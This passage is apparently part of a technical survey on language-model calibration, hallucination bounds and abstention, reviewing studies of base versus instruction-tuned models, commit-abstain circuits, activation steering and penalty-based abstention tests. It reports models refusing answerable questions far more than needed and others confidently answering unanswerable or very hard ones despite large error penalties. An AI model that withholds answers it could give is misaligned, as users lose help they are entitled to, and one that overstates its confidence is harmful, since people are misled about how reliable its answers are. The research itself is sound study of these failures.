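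Base models that answer immediately, in either short form, should be calibrated according to this argument, and they were in nearly all of those evaluations. Models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as the largest, and more accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. A weak model's confidence can therefore be reliable, although it will be high less often.

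The calibration errors for three sizes of Qwen3 on the competition problems show the pattern. The measure is a smoothed version of the average gap between confidence and accuracy, where 0 is perfect:

| Version and response style | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, word or phrase | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Base, sentence | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Base, chain of thought | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
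| Instruction-tuned, word or phrase | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.951 |
| Instruction-tuned, sentence | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.504 |
| Instruction-tuned, chain of thought | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.154 |

An error of 0.95 is possible only if a model gives nearly the same response every time and is nearly always wrong. This figure may partly reflect the format of the replies, because Qwen models in particular sometimes wrote out their reasoning when the prompt asked for a single word. Nakkiran and colleagues removed long replies of this sort but may have missed some. The sentence row is a safer guide to how much instruction tuning can increase the error.

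They also tested the step of the argument about self-prediction. For each response style and each of the five Qwen2.5 base models from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, they trained a small add-on to output the model's final answer immediately, and measured how far its predictions were from the model's actual distribution of answers on GSM8K. Models whose answers were easy to predict were well calibrated. Prediction error and calibration error were both large only in the chain-of-thought runs and for the smallest model answering in sentences. This supports the argument, though with only 15 data points the correlation depends heavily on the contrast between chain of thought and everything else.

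*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) notes that earlier evidence for calibration by meaning came from short, single-step answers, and it examines long scientific answers in which later steps depend on earlier ones.

### How instruction tuning changes the probabilities

The first step of the argument applies only to training with a proper scoring rule, so it gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning. Rewarding right answers encourages the model to concentrate on its best guess. If one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 40% chance, the model gets a higher average reward by always giving the first than by giving each in proportion to its chance of being right. Confidence estimated from the model's samples would then be 100%.

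A comparison within one family of models separates the effect of the loss from that of the examples. Nakkiran and colleagues tested the base model Mistral-7B, a version further trained on example responses with cross-entropy, and a third version that had also gone through direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the better response of each pair. The third was by far the worst calibrated. The 2025 version of the paper attributed poor calibration to reinforcement learning, while the later conference abstract attributes it to "instruction-tuning procedures" in general. The broader wording fits this comparison, since direct preference optimization learns from a fixed set of pairs and does not sample new responses for a grader to score.

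Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, asked whether the chat format is to blame instead. They compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and ran the tuned versions both with and without the chat template, the markup that separates the user's words from the assistant's. They read confidence from the probabilities of the four answer letters. The averages over the six models are:

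| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| Instruction-tuned, no chat template | 71.8% | 0.193 |
| Instruction-tuned, chat template | 72.9% | 0.220 |

Tuning caused most of the damage, and the template added a little. The effect varied widely between models. The error rose from 0.057 to 0.109 for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and from 0.062 to 0.421 for Gemma 3 with 4 billion. All six tuned models were more accurate than their base versions, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have seen an improvement.

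The template matters more when a model has to rate an answer that is already in the conversation. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's. Models were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in the answer when it was in the assistant's turn, depending on how the question was asked.

Asking tuned models to state a percentage in words did not restore the calibration lost in tuning. The base models' stated percentages were also poor, with an average error of 0.39 across all answer options, compared with 0.06 for their letter probabilities. Next-token training therefore gives a base model well-calibrated probabilities but not the ability to report them in words.

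### Why chain of thought breaks calibration

A model that reasons before it answers usually cannot predict its final answer from the question alone. This is why the reasoning helps, and also why the third step of the argument fails. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were calibrated on mathematics when they answered immediately but poorly calibrated on the same problems when they reasoned first.

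The base models were underconfident. On GSM8K their most common final answer was almost always right, but individual samples often contained faulty reasoning. If 30 of 50 samples reach the right answer and the other 20 give various wrong ones, the semantic confidence is 0.60, while the most common answer's chance of being right is close to 1. A system with a threshold of 0.8 would withhold that answer. Instruction-tuned models with chain of thought were also underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the competition problems, so a single correction would not work for both sets of problems.

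Underconfidence of this kind is less dangerous than overconfidence, and an operator with some labeled problems could correct much of it by rescaling. But it means the agreement rate among reasoned answers is not a correctness probability, even in a base model. Drawing 50 reasoned samples for every question also takes a lot of compute.

### A small loss can hide a wrong decision

Calibration removes large, systematic errors in confidence. Decisions near the threshold depend on small ones. Suppose the correctness probability for a kind of question is 0.80 and the abstention threshold is 0.82, which corresponds to a penalty of about 4.6 points for an error. The system should abstain. If the model estimates the probability at 0.84, the system answers and loses 0.11 points per question on average. The excess loss from the wrong estimate is

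0.80 × log(0.80/0.84) + 0.20 × log(0.20/0.16) ≈ 0.006 nats

The loss with the correct estimate is 0.500 nats, so it has risen only to 0.506. Two other estimates for the same question show how loosely the loss tracks the decision:

| Model's estimate | Excess loss (nats) | Decision | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 0.006 | Answer | −0.11 |
| 0.76 | 0.005 | Abstain | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.193 | Abstain | 0 |

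The estimate of 0.50 leads to a better decision than the estimate of 0.84, even though its excess loss is more than 30 times as large. Cross-entropy penalizes an estimate for its distance from the true probability, regardless of which side of the threshold it falls on.

A low loss limits how much wrong decisions can lower the score. If an estimate is off by e, the resulting decision can lower the score by at most e/(1 − t) points per question, where t is the threshold. For e = 0.04 and t = 0.82, that is 0.22 points. The excess loss shrinks roughly with the square of e, so cutting the excess loss to a hundredth cuts this maximum only to about a tenth.

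Pretraining also averages the loss over every token. If the answer is one token in a passage of 1,000, correcting the estimate from 0.84 to 0.80 would lower the average loss on that passage by less than 0.00001 nats. Better predictions of commas, common phrases and names can together lower the loss far more.

### Why the gap between the top two tokens keeps growing

The training text usually shows one continuation for a given context, without saying how likely the others were. Take a case with two possible tokens, and let m be the logit of the token that actually came next minus the logit of the other. The cross-entropy loss is

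log(1 + e^(−m))

When the gap m is 2, the loss is 0.127. It falls to 0.0067 at m = 5 and 0.000045 at m = 10, but never reaches zero, so a larger gap always lowers it. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran, 2026) contrasts this with a margin loss, where training stops widening the gap once it reaches a chosen size. The paper presents this contrast as a property of the two losses. Its experiments measure training and test loss, not the gap.

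*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains a mathematical result about simple classifiers that can perfectly separate two classes of training data with a straight boundary. No finite set of weights minimizes the loss. Gradient descent increases the size of the weights without limit, while the direction of the boundary converges to the one that stays farthest from the nearest examples. Something similar happens in deeper networks. In experiments by Lyu and Li on the image sets MNIST and CIFAR, summarized in *Position* (2026), the margin kept growing after training error reached zero, even relative to the size of the weights.

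Language differs from these cases because the same context can have several continuations. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* treats the training data as a set of distinct contexts, each with its own distribution over a few of the possible tokens, and gives conditions under which a linear model can reach the lowest loss those distributions allow. If "What is the capital of Australia?" occurs ten times, followed eight times by "Canberra" and twice by "Sydney", the loss is lowest when the logits of the two differ by log 4, or about 1.39. The frequencies in the text therefore set a finite gap between these two answers. "Melbourne" never follows the question, so the loss keeps falling as the gap between "Canberra" and "Melbourne" grows, however large it already is.

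Most long contexts occur only once, so training on any one of them alone would keep widening the logit gap. Pretraining prevents this because the model cannot fit every context separately and developers stop before the held-out loss rises. The risk is greater when developers make several passes over a small set of examples with one approved response each. A question with a certain answer and one that is a close call can then both end up with a gap of 10, so the logits and probabilities no longer distinguish them.

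Kavian and colleagues use margins to bound how well next-token ranking carries over from training data to new text. They define the margin at each position as the logarithm of the ratio of the observed token's probability to the highest probability of any other token. If most margins in the training data are large, the observed token will rank first about as often in new text as in training. For a linear model, the bound on the difference between training and test performance is proportional to (C/θ)², where C limits the size of the weights and θ (theta) is the required margin. Doubling all the weights doubles every margin but leaves the bound unchanged, so scaling up the logits brings no benefit. The bound concerns whether the right token ranks first, and it does not guarantee that a wide margin means a high chance of being right on a particular question.

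Developers can keep training from widening the logit gap indefinitely by changing the target. Label smoothing trains the model towards, for example, 90% for the given label and 10% for the rest, so with two tokens the optimal gap is log 9, or about 2.2. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models were less calibrated than their base versions in every language it tested, and that smoothing the labels of the tuning data improved calibration with little loss of accuracy. However, the smoothing is the same for every example, so it limits overconfidence but gives the model no information about which questions are close calls.

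When a text is ambiguous, the ideal prediction averages over every explanation that fits it, and there may be too many to compute. In *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive*, Gagnon, Elmoznino and colleagues built artificial sequences for which the ideal prediction is known. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, predicted poorly in the highly ambiguous cases at every model size tested. If natural text behaves the same way, a model's probabilities will be least accurate in many of the cases where the gaps between them are small and abstaining is a serious option.

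### Facts that appear once in training

Calibration makes some errors unavoidable for a model that always produces a statement. Kalai and Vempala showed this for arbitrary facts, which nobody can infer from other facts. Their example is a post reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A model that has not seen the post cannot tell this claim from the many similar ones that are false.

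Calibration here compares a model's output with text in general. If a model produces each of several pieces of information with probability z, each should on average make up a share z of what people write. Some of what people write next will be facts missing from the training data, and a calibrated model has to give new statements a total probability of about that share. Since the model cannot distinguish true new statements from false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous, nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

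A classic method from Good and Turing estimates how much is missing: it is about equal to the share of the training facts that appear exactly once. With n training documents, the bound that holds with at least 99% probability is

rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

The paper's text beside the formula gives 60 and 6 for the two constants. Suppose half of all posts about lunches appear once, there are a million falsehoods for each fact, and n is one million. A perfectly calibrated model then produces false lunch reports at a rate of at least 0.50 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 49%.

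Kalai and Vempala's bound assumes ideal training data with no false statements, at most one fact per document, and no prompt. It also assumes that all unseen statements are, on average, equally probable given the training data. The bound is weak for facts that many documents repeat. Kalai and Vempala expect most titles of books and articles to appear several times, so they see no statistical reason why a model must invent references. They also see no statistical reason why it must make arithmetic errors, because it can learn the rules.

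Giving up calibration does not by itself remove the errors. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, work in the same framework and define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements outside its training data. A model that never produces such statements makes no errors in this framework, because the training data are all true. A model that does produce them will, with high probability, produce some false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. Collecting more text does not help if the innovation rate stays the same. Das and Srivastava do not treat abstention, but their result implies that abstentions would have to replace statements outside the training data.

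### From judging answers to generating them

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues extend the bound to prompts and to replies of "I don't know" by relating generation to a simpler task, deciding whether a given response is valid. Half the cases in this task are valid responses drawn from the training distribution, and half are errors drawn uniformly from all plausible errors. Any language model can be used as a classifier for this task by labeling a response valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible errors.

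With V for the number of valid responses, the result without prompts is

rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × rate of misjudged cases − V/E − δ

where δ (delta) measures miscalibration at the single cut-off 1/E. It is the difference between the share of training text above the cut-off and the share of the model's own output above it.

The judge can fail by accepting errors or by rejecting valid responses. Each error it accepts has a probability above 1/E, so if it accepts a tenth of all errors, the model generates those errors at least a tenth of the time. Suppose the judge also rejects valid responses that make up a fifth of the training text. By calibration, about a fifth of the model's output also lies below the cut-off. At most V/E of the model's output can be valid responses below the cut-off, because there are V valid responses and each of those below it has a probability of at most 1/E.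 The rest of the output below the cut-off consists of errors. Adding the errors above and below the cut-off gives the bound, and the factor of 2 appears because errors and valid responses each make up half of the judging task.

Kalai and colleagues use the same argument about slopes that underlies semantic calibration to explain why δ should be small after pretraining. If δ were large, the model could lower its loss by raising or lowering the probability of everything above the cut-off.

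For birthdays there are 364 wrong dates per person and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If the birthdays seen once make up 20% of the training examples, the model's error rate is at least

0.20 − 2/364 − (35 + 6 log N)/√N − δ

with 99% probability, where N is the number of training examples. For a calibrated model this comes to 18% with 100 million examples but only about 8% with one million, so the familiar summary, that a base model should get at least 20% wrong, holds only for very large N. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learner whose error rate is close to the share of facts seen once, so the bound cannot be much higher in general.

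The same relation also applies to errors unrelated to rare facts. A model that uses only the previous two words cannot determine whether "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind". If half the prompts begin with "She" and half with "He", and the model must choose one of the two endings, it errs at least half the time. Using a model that processes the whole sentence would help, but adding more data would not.

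### Room for abstention

Neither result makes errors inevitable for a model that may abstain. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge this, and expect post-training to reduce false statements but make the model somewhat less calibrated. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It makes no errors but predicts text poorly.

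The bound accounts for this through δ. Suppose the writers of the training text gave a date in 80% of cases and wrote "I don't know" in 20%. A model that always replies "I don't know" gives that reply a probability of 1, which is above the cut-off, while its probability in the training text is only 0.20. The difference, 0.80, is the model's δ, and it makes the lower bound on the model's error rate negative.

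A developer can also keep the calibrated probabilities and change how the system uses them. Suppose a calibrated base model is asked for a birthday that never appeared in training, and it gives "I don't know" a probability of 20% and each date about 0.22%. The system states a wrong date almost 80% of the time if it samples its reply, but abstains if it chooses the most probable one. That abstention depends on how often the writers of the training text wrote "I don't know". If they had written it only 0.2% of the time, each date would have a probability of about 0.27%, and the most probable reply would be a date. Chow's rule abstains in both cases unless the penalty for an error is almost zero.

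## Whether models act on their own uncertainty

A model can have a usable estimate of its own uncertainty and still answer when it should abstain. Every rule for abstaining relies on this estimate controlling whether the model answers, but next-token training does not guarantee that it does. Researchers have tested the connection by comparing models' uncertainty estimates with their choices, altering signals inside the models, and changing the penalty for errors.

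### The commit-abstain margin

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measure a model's preference for answering just before it produces the first token of its reply. They separate out 17 tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as "I" (as in "I don't know"), "Unfortunately" and "Unknown", and count every other token as the beginning of an answer. The commit-abstain margin for a prompt x is

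Δ(x) = highest logit among answer tokens − highest logit among abstention tokens

If the highest logits are 14.0 for "Paris" and 12.5 for "I", the margin is 1.5 in favour of answering, and "Paris" is about 4.5 times as probable as "I". The margin compares only the two leading tokens, so it can be negative even when the total probability of answering is high. If "I" has a probability of 10% and each of ten city names has 9%, the margin is slightly negative, although the cities together have 90%. Nguyen and colleagues always had the models choose the most probable token, which in this example would be "I".

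The 17 tokens came from the first tokens of abstentions that the models wrote in reply to 1,000 unanswerable questions, and human annotators checked them. The sign of the margin matched the full reply in 97.6% of cases. Most mismatches were replies that began like an answer and then abstained.

The margin can also show which parts of the model favor answering. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each position separately. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total, and the final layer converts that total into logits. The margin is therefore also a sum:

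Δ(x) = κ(x) + v₁(x) + v₂(x) + … + v_K(x)

Here v₁ is the amount that the first component adds to the leading answer token's logit minus the amount it adds to the leading abstention token's, and so on for all K components. κ (kappa) is the rest of the margin, such as the input's contribution. If κ is 0.5 and three components contribute +3.0, +1.0 and −2.5, the margin is 2.0.

The model rescales the running total before it computes the logits, and the split simplifies this by treating the scaling factor as fixed. Removing a component that contributes +3.0 would also not necessarily lower the margin by 3.0, because later components would then receive different inputs.

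### Errors in both directions

Nguyen and colleagues tested ten instruction-tuned models from five families, with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks: KUQ, SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue. The unanswerable questions in KUQ are about things like unsolved problems and future events. Those in SQuAD 2.0 ask for information that the accompanying passage does not contain, and those in MuSiQue lack one of the documents needed for the answer.

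The margin was usually higher for answerable questions than for unanswerable ones (mean AUROC 0.811, range 0.640 to 0.913). The model computes the margin from its hidden state, so the hidden state must contain information about whether the question has an answer. But the margin favored answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. Nguyen and colleagues call this "unsupported commitment" and describe it as a failure of control rather than of knowledge.

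The opposite error was just as common in their results. On average, the margin favored abstaining on about 29% of the answerable questions. Llama 3.1 8B answered only 1.6% of the unanswerable MuSiQue questions but abstained on 74% of the answerable ones. Its margin had an AUROC of 0.875 on MuSiQue, so it ranked the questions well, but zero was a poor cut-off.

Some of the apparent errors also depend on debatable labels. One question in the KUQ benchmark is whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. KUQ labels it unanswerable, so Llama 3.2 3B's "yes" counts as an error, though many readers would accept it.

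### Whether abstention follows confidence

Chow's rule mainly addresses wrong answers to answerable questions, which Nguyen and colleagues did not study. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 1,000 answerable factual questions from SimpleQA, giving each question four possible answers.

In the first phase, the models had to choose one of four options. The confidence score was the probability of the chosen option, rescaled using a separate set of 1,000 questions. The second phase repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining. This phase's prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one, and advice that it was better to be "safe than sorry".

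GPT-4o got 63.7% of questions right when it had to answer. With the option to abstain, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on 56.6%. Its confidence was measured in a first phase without that option, so the option could not have influenced the confidence scores. A rise of 10 percentage points in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. Confidence predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia did.

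GPT-4o nevertheless used its confidence inefficiently. It answered correctly on only 69.1% of the questions it chose to answer. On the calibration questions, the confidence score had an AUROC of 0.90. If the score ranked the test questions equally well, keeping only the 43.4% of first-phase answers with the highest confidence would have given an accuracy of at least 81%, for any ranking with that AUROC. But the score may have ranked the test questions less well. For Gemma 3 27B, Kumaran and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.81 in one analysis and 0.62 in another.

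They also estimated that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer and abstain at a confidence of about 77%, after accounting for question difficulty. However, the coefficients of their simplest model, with confidence as the only predictor, imply about 56%. The figure therefore describes GPT-4o's behavior only roughly and is not a threshold that anyone could read out of GPT-4o.

In all four models, answer probabilities and the model's own confidence ratings each helped to predict abstention, even after the analysis accounted for the other. The ratings came from a separate step in which each model saw its earlier answer and rated it in one of ten categories from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They were worse than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, and the two measures correlated only weakly, at about 0.3 to 0.4.

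Kumaran and colleagues suggest that both measures reflect part of a richer internal state. In Gemma, a linear formula applied to the activations (the numbers inside the network) just before the answer explained 58% of the variation in the probability-based score and 39% of the variation in the ratings. The extra information in the activations helped predict whether the model would abstain, but the activations were no better than the probability-based score at identifying right answers (AUROC of 0.59 compared with 0.62).

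### Changing the signal inside the model

Confidence and abstention could be correlated because both depend on something else. The third phase therefore used activation steering, which adds a chosen set of numbers to a model's activations while it processes a prompt.

Kumaran and colleagues selected 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly when it could also abstain. In 25 of them, the best answer was far more probable than abstaining, and in the other 25 the gap was small. They used the difference between the two groups' average activations as the steering direction. Adding it should make the model act as if it were more confident, and subtracting it should have the opposite effect. They set the base change at 3% of the activations' usual size and applied between half and twice that amount.

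Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the 500 new questions. Steering made a small change to the model's activations. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised the abstention rate to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%, averaged over layers 30 to 40.

It is less clear that the change acted on the model's confidence that it was right. The steering direction may instead represent a general inclination to choose the fifth option, because the two groups differed in the gap between answering and abstaining. Kumaran and colleagues used only correct answers so that accuracy would not differ between the groups, but this does not show which explanation is right.

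They also estimated that about 67% of the effect came through a shift of probability from abstaining to the answers, and about 26% through a change in how often the model abstained at a given level of confidence. The 67% figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because the shift includes the probability of the abstention option itself. Gemma always chose its most probable option, so that probability nearly determines whether it abstained, which is the outcome the shift is supposed to explain.

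The accuracy results are another reason for caution, because the preference that steering changed was only loosely related to correctness. Coverage fell from 93% under the strongest steering towards high confidence to 33.5% under the strongest steering towards low confidence, but accuracy among the answered questions rose only from 53.7% to 59.2%. If steering did not otherwise change Gemma's answers, about 51% of the additional answers it withheld were right. Steering with a direction taken from the first phase, when the models could not abstain, would test more clearly whether confidence in an answer drives the choice to answer or abstain.

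### Finding the components behind the choice

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that produce the preference. They attached a gate to individual heads and MLPs, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the component's output. A gate at 1 leaves the output unchanged, and a gate at 0 removes it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Rank the components by how much more they contribute to the margin on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, and select 72 to 87 candidates per model.
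2. Train all the gates together, leaving the model's own weights fixed, to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
3. Continue training from that point with added pressure to open every gate. Components whose gates stay below 0.5 anyway count as abstention-promoting.
4. Go back to the gates from step 2 and continue with added pressure to close every gate. Components whose gates stay above 0.5 count as commitment-promoting.
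5. Discard components that simply follow the pressure. Repeat the procedure from ten random starting points and keep a component only if it has the same role in at least eight.

Nguyen and colleagues call the remaining components the Commit-Abstain Circuit. It contained 2.0% to 11.8% of all heads and MLPs (median 5.2%). Summing only the circuit's contributions gave the correct sign of the margin in 88% of cases, and most of the exceptions had small margins.

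Over roughly the first 80% of a model's layers, the contributions added up in favor of answering, even on questions where the model went on to abstain. After that, the total fell sharply when the model correctly abstained, but when it wrongly answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through the layers and then fell too little. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that early components build up a commitment to answering and later ones correct it too weakly.

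The names of the two groups can mislead, because a gate responds to the difference between answerable and unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues describe a component that adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. They label it abstention-promoting, although it favors answering in both cases, because closing its gate improves the separation. By the same rule, a component that contributes −0.3 on answerable questions and −1.5 on unanswerable ones is commitment-promoting, even though it pushes the model to abstain on questions it should not answer.

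This could explain a result that Nguyen and colleagues find counterintuitive. When they removed the commitment-promoting components, 31.7% of all cases changed from abstaining to answering and 3.4% changed the other way. The AUROC fell by 0.17, compared with 0.07 when they removed an equal number of random components. Both effects would be expected if the commitment-promoting components contain much of the model's signal for abstaining.

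Removing the abstention-promoting components also led to more answering on average, with 17.1% of cases changing towards answering and 7.8% towards abstaining. But two models, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4-mini, account for more than half of the changes towards answering. In four of the ten models, more cases changed towards abstaining than towards answering.

Amplifying the components produced effects that better matched their names. Amplifying the commitment-promoting group to up to three times its normal strength reduced wrongful abstentions from 32.0% to 21.0% of answerable questions, but raised wrongful answers from 29.6% to 41.8% of unanswerable ones. Amplifying the other group had roughly the reverse effect. In both cases, one kind of error fell as the other rose, much as if someone had moved the cut-off.

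At much higher strengths, the commitment-promoting group almost eliminated wrongful abstentions, but the abstention-promoting group left many wrongful answers even at 1,000 times its normal strength. Nguyen and colleagues take this as evidence that the corrective signal is too weak. But such a large output far outweighs everything else that reaches the later layers, so the result may be of little use for understanding normal operation. The experiments give good evidence that a small set of components strongly affects the choice, but weaker evidence that early components favor answering and late ones favor abstaining.

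### Using information that the margin loses

Adding the contributions of the circuit's components discards information. Contributions of +3 and −1 give the same total as +2 and 0, but the first pair may be typical of unanswerable questions and the second of answerable ones. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small neural network on the separate contributions to estimate how likely a question was to be answerable. The system abstained when the estimate was below a threshold chosen on held-out questions.

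On the test questions, this policy's accuracy in choosing between answering and abstaining was 81.4%, 12.2 percentage points higher than with the sign of the margin. It wrongly abstained on 12.7% of answerable questions, compared with 32.0% when using the sign. Most of the improvement did not require a neural network, since logistic regression on the same inputs gained 10.6 points. A policy trained on an equal number of components from outside the circuit was right 69.4% of the time, almost the same as the margin alone.

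The accuracy comparison somewhat favors the policy, because its threshold was tuned while the margin's stayed at zero. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, and it rose from 0.782 to 0.864. The hidden state therefore contained information about answerability that the model's own choice did not use.

Accuracy rose by about 22 points on KUQ but only by 7 or 8 on the other two benchmarks. KUQ may be easier for a trained classifier, which could recognize questions about the future and unsolved problems by their topic or wording. Without further training, the policy still beat the margin by an average of 6.9 points on two new benchmarks, HotpotQA and SelfAware. A rival confidence probe trained on complete activations averaged 79.2% on the original three benchmarks, so the circuit is not the only place to find this information.

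### Giving the model a threshold

An abstention policy should also change when the required confidence changes. In the fourth phase of their study, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to silently estimate the chance that their answer was right. The models were to give the answer if the estimate was above a stated threshold T, and otherwise to choose a fifth option, which meant asking an all-knowing model for advice. The researchers varied T from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

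GPT-4o abstained more as T rose, and first-phase confidence and T had about equally strong effects on its choices. But it did not apply the instruction literally. According to the fitted model, the threshold at which GPT-4o was equally likely to answer and abstain was approximately

T₅₀ = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

with both quantities in percent. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have T₅₀ equal to its confidence. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o's was only about 46%, so it often abstained when the instruction called for an answer. The extra caution did little for accuracy, which rose by only about 1.1 points among answered questions for every 10-point increase in T. The ideal multiplier is 1, and the other models' were 1.05 for DeepSeek, 1.49 for Qwen and 0.66 for Gemma.

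The wording of the instruction strongly affected how often models abstained. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on less than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on only about a third above that. Kumaran and colleagues then had another model write 20 paraphrases of it and used the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. They also left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it had abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase. Their results therefore describe models and prompts that produce a reasonable number of abstentions.

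### Giving the model only a penalty

Users often know roughly how bad an error would be but haven't worked out a threshold. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this situation in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* with a framework called RiskEval. The prompt gave the point system behind Chow's rule, including the penalty λ, but not the resulting threshold, and asked for the model's best answer and its confidence. The penalties went up to 100, for which the threshold is about 0.99.

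The ten models included GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. Wang and colleagues call several of them frontier models, though many were the smaller, cheaper versions in their families. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a very difficult test of expert knowledge; GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions; and GSM8K.

The models' stated confidence and rate of abstention changed little as the penalty for wrong answers rose. Confidence should stay stable, because a larger penalty does not make the same answer less likely to be right. But the models should have abstained much more often on the harder questions as the penalty rose, and they still answered nearly all of them.

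Wang and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if a separate program had applied Chow's rule to the stated confidence. The following results are for HLE, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The scores are points per question divided by 1 + λ, so that a wrong answer to every question would score close to −1:

| Model | Mean stated confidence | Calibration error | Score with the model's choices | Score with Chow's rule |
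|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.888 | 0.499 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.670 | 0.580 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.506 | 0.479 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | 0.761 | 0.474 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.772 | 0.786 | −0.842 | −0.185 |

The rule helped every model, which means the models had failed to use information in their own reports. But all the scores remained negative, so a system that abstained on every question would have done better. The models were far too confident on HLE, and no decision rule can fully compensate for that. On GPQA, Gemini-3-Flash had a calibration error of only 0.058, and applying the rule raised its average score over all penalties slightly, from 0.366 to 0.386.

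Overconfidence also complicates one of the study's main measures, which is how often a model's choices agree with Chow's rule given its stated confidence. A model that always answered and always claimed to be certain would have perfect agreement. On HLE at high penalties, Gemini-2.5-Flash had the highest agreement, at 62%, and a calibration error of 0.726.

A second version of the prompt told the models to use their confidence to decide and to abstain if they were not confident enough. This instruction barely changed their behavior, so the original result was not simply due to its absence.

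### Whether the findings conflict

The two studies differed in almost every part of the test:

| | Four-phase study | RiskEval |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Facts, with four possible answers | Expert questions, graduate science and school mathematics |
| Reply | One option number, without written reasoning | An answer in the model's own words, with reasoning in some models |
| Guidance on abstaining | Advice to be safe, or a required confidence | Points for each outcome |
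| Meaning of abstaining | A fifth option, which in the last phase brought expert advice | A score of 0 |

Both findings can be true because the studies tested different things. Kumaran and colleagues mainly tested whether abstention depends on confidence across questions, while Wang and colleagues tested whether the confidence threshold for abstaining changes with the penalty for wrong answers. A model that always abstained when its confidence was below 20% would be using its confidence but ignoring the penalty.

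The four-phase study also stated the confidence threshold in its instructions, so the models did not have to work out that a penalty of 9 calls for 90% confidence. This calculation probably does not explain the whole difference, because the models still guessed at a penalty of 100, which obviously makes an uncertain guess a bad choice. RiskEval's request for a "best answer" may have encouraged them to answer. Gemma's response to the paraphrased instructions shows that wording can have a large effect even when the threshold is the same.

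A direct test would give the same models the same questions under equivalent instructions, such as a required confidence of 90% in one condition and a penalty of 9 in the other. Neither study did this, so any difference between their results could come from the instructions, the questions, the reply format or the models. Newer versions have also replaced many of the models in both studies and may abstain at different rates.

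## Rewarding abstention as one of the model's actions

In the RiskEval tests, a penalty stated in the prompt barely changed how often models abstained. Developers can instead use labeled examples or rewards to train a model to give "I don't know" as one of its responses. The model then decides whether to answer as it writes its reply, so no separate program has to apply a threshold.

### Labeling questions by what the model knows

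Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to give the reference answer to every question, even those it had no way of answering. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) argue that this teaches models to guess. Their method, now a common baseline, first has the model answer every training question once. If the answer matches the reference, the training example ends with "I am sure"; otherwise, it ends with "I am unsure". Both kinds of example contain the correct answer. The model then trains on them with the usual cross-entropy loss.

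A variant called R-Tuning-R comes closer to abstention. It replaces the reference answer to each question the model got wrong with one of 16 phrases, such as "The answer is unknown". Zhang and colleagues tested it on ParaRel, a set of factual questions, and on the multiple-choice test MMLU. The results for LLaMA-13B were:

| Test questions | Share answered | Accuracy on those | Original model on the same questions | Ordinary fine-tuning, all questions |
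|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, subjects seen in training | 44.0% | 87.1% | 78.5% | 66.5% |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 30.2% | 76.1% | 69.0% | 41.8% |
| MMLU, subjects seen in training | 42.5% | 57.5% | 55.5% | 43.0% |
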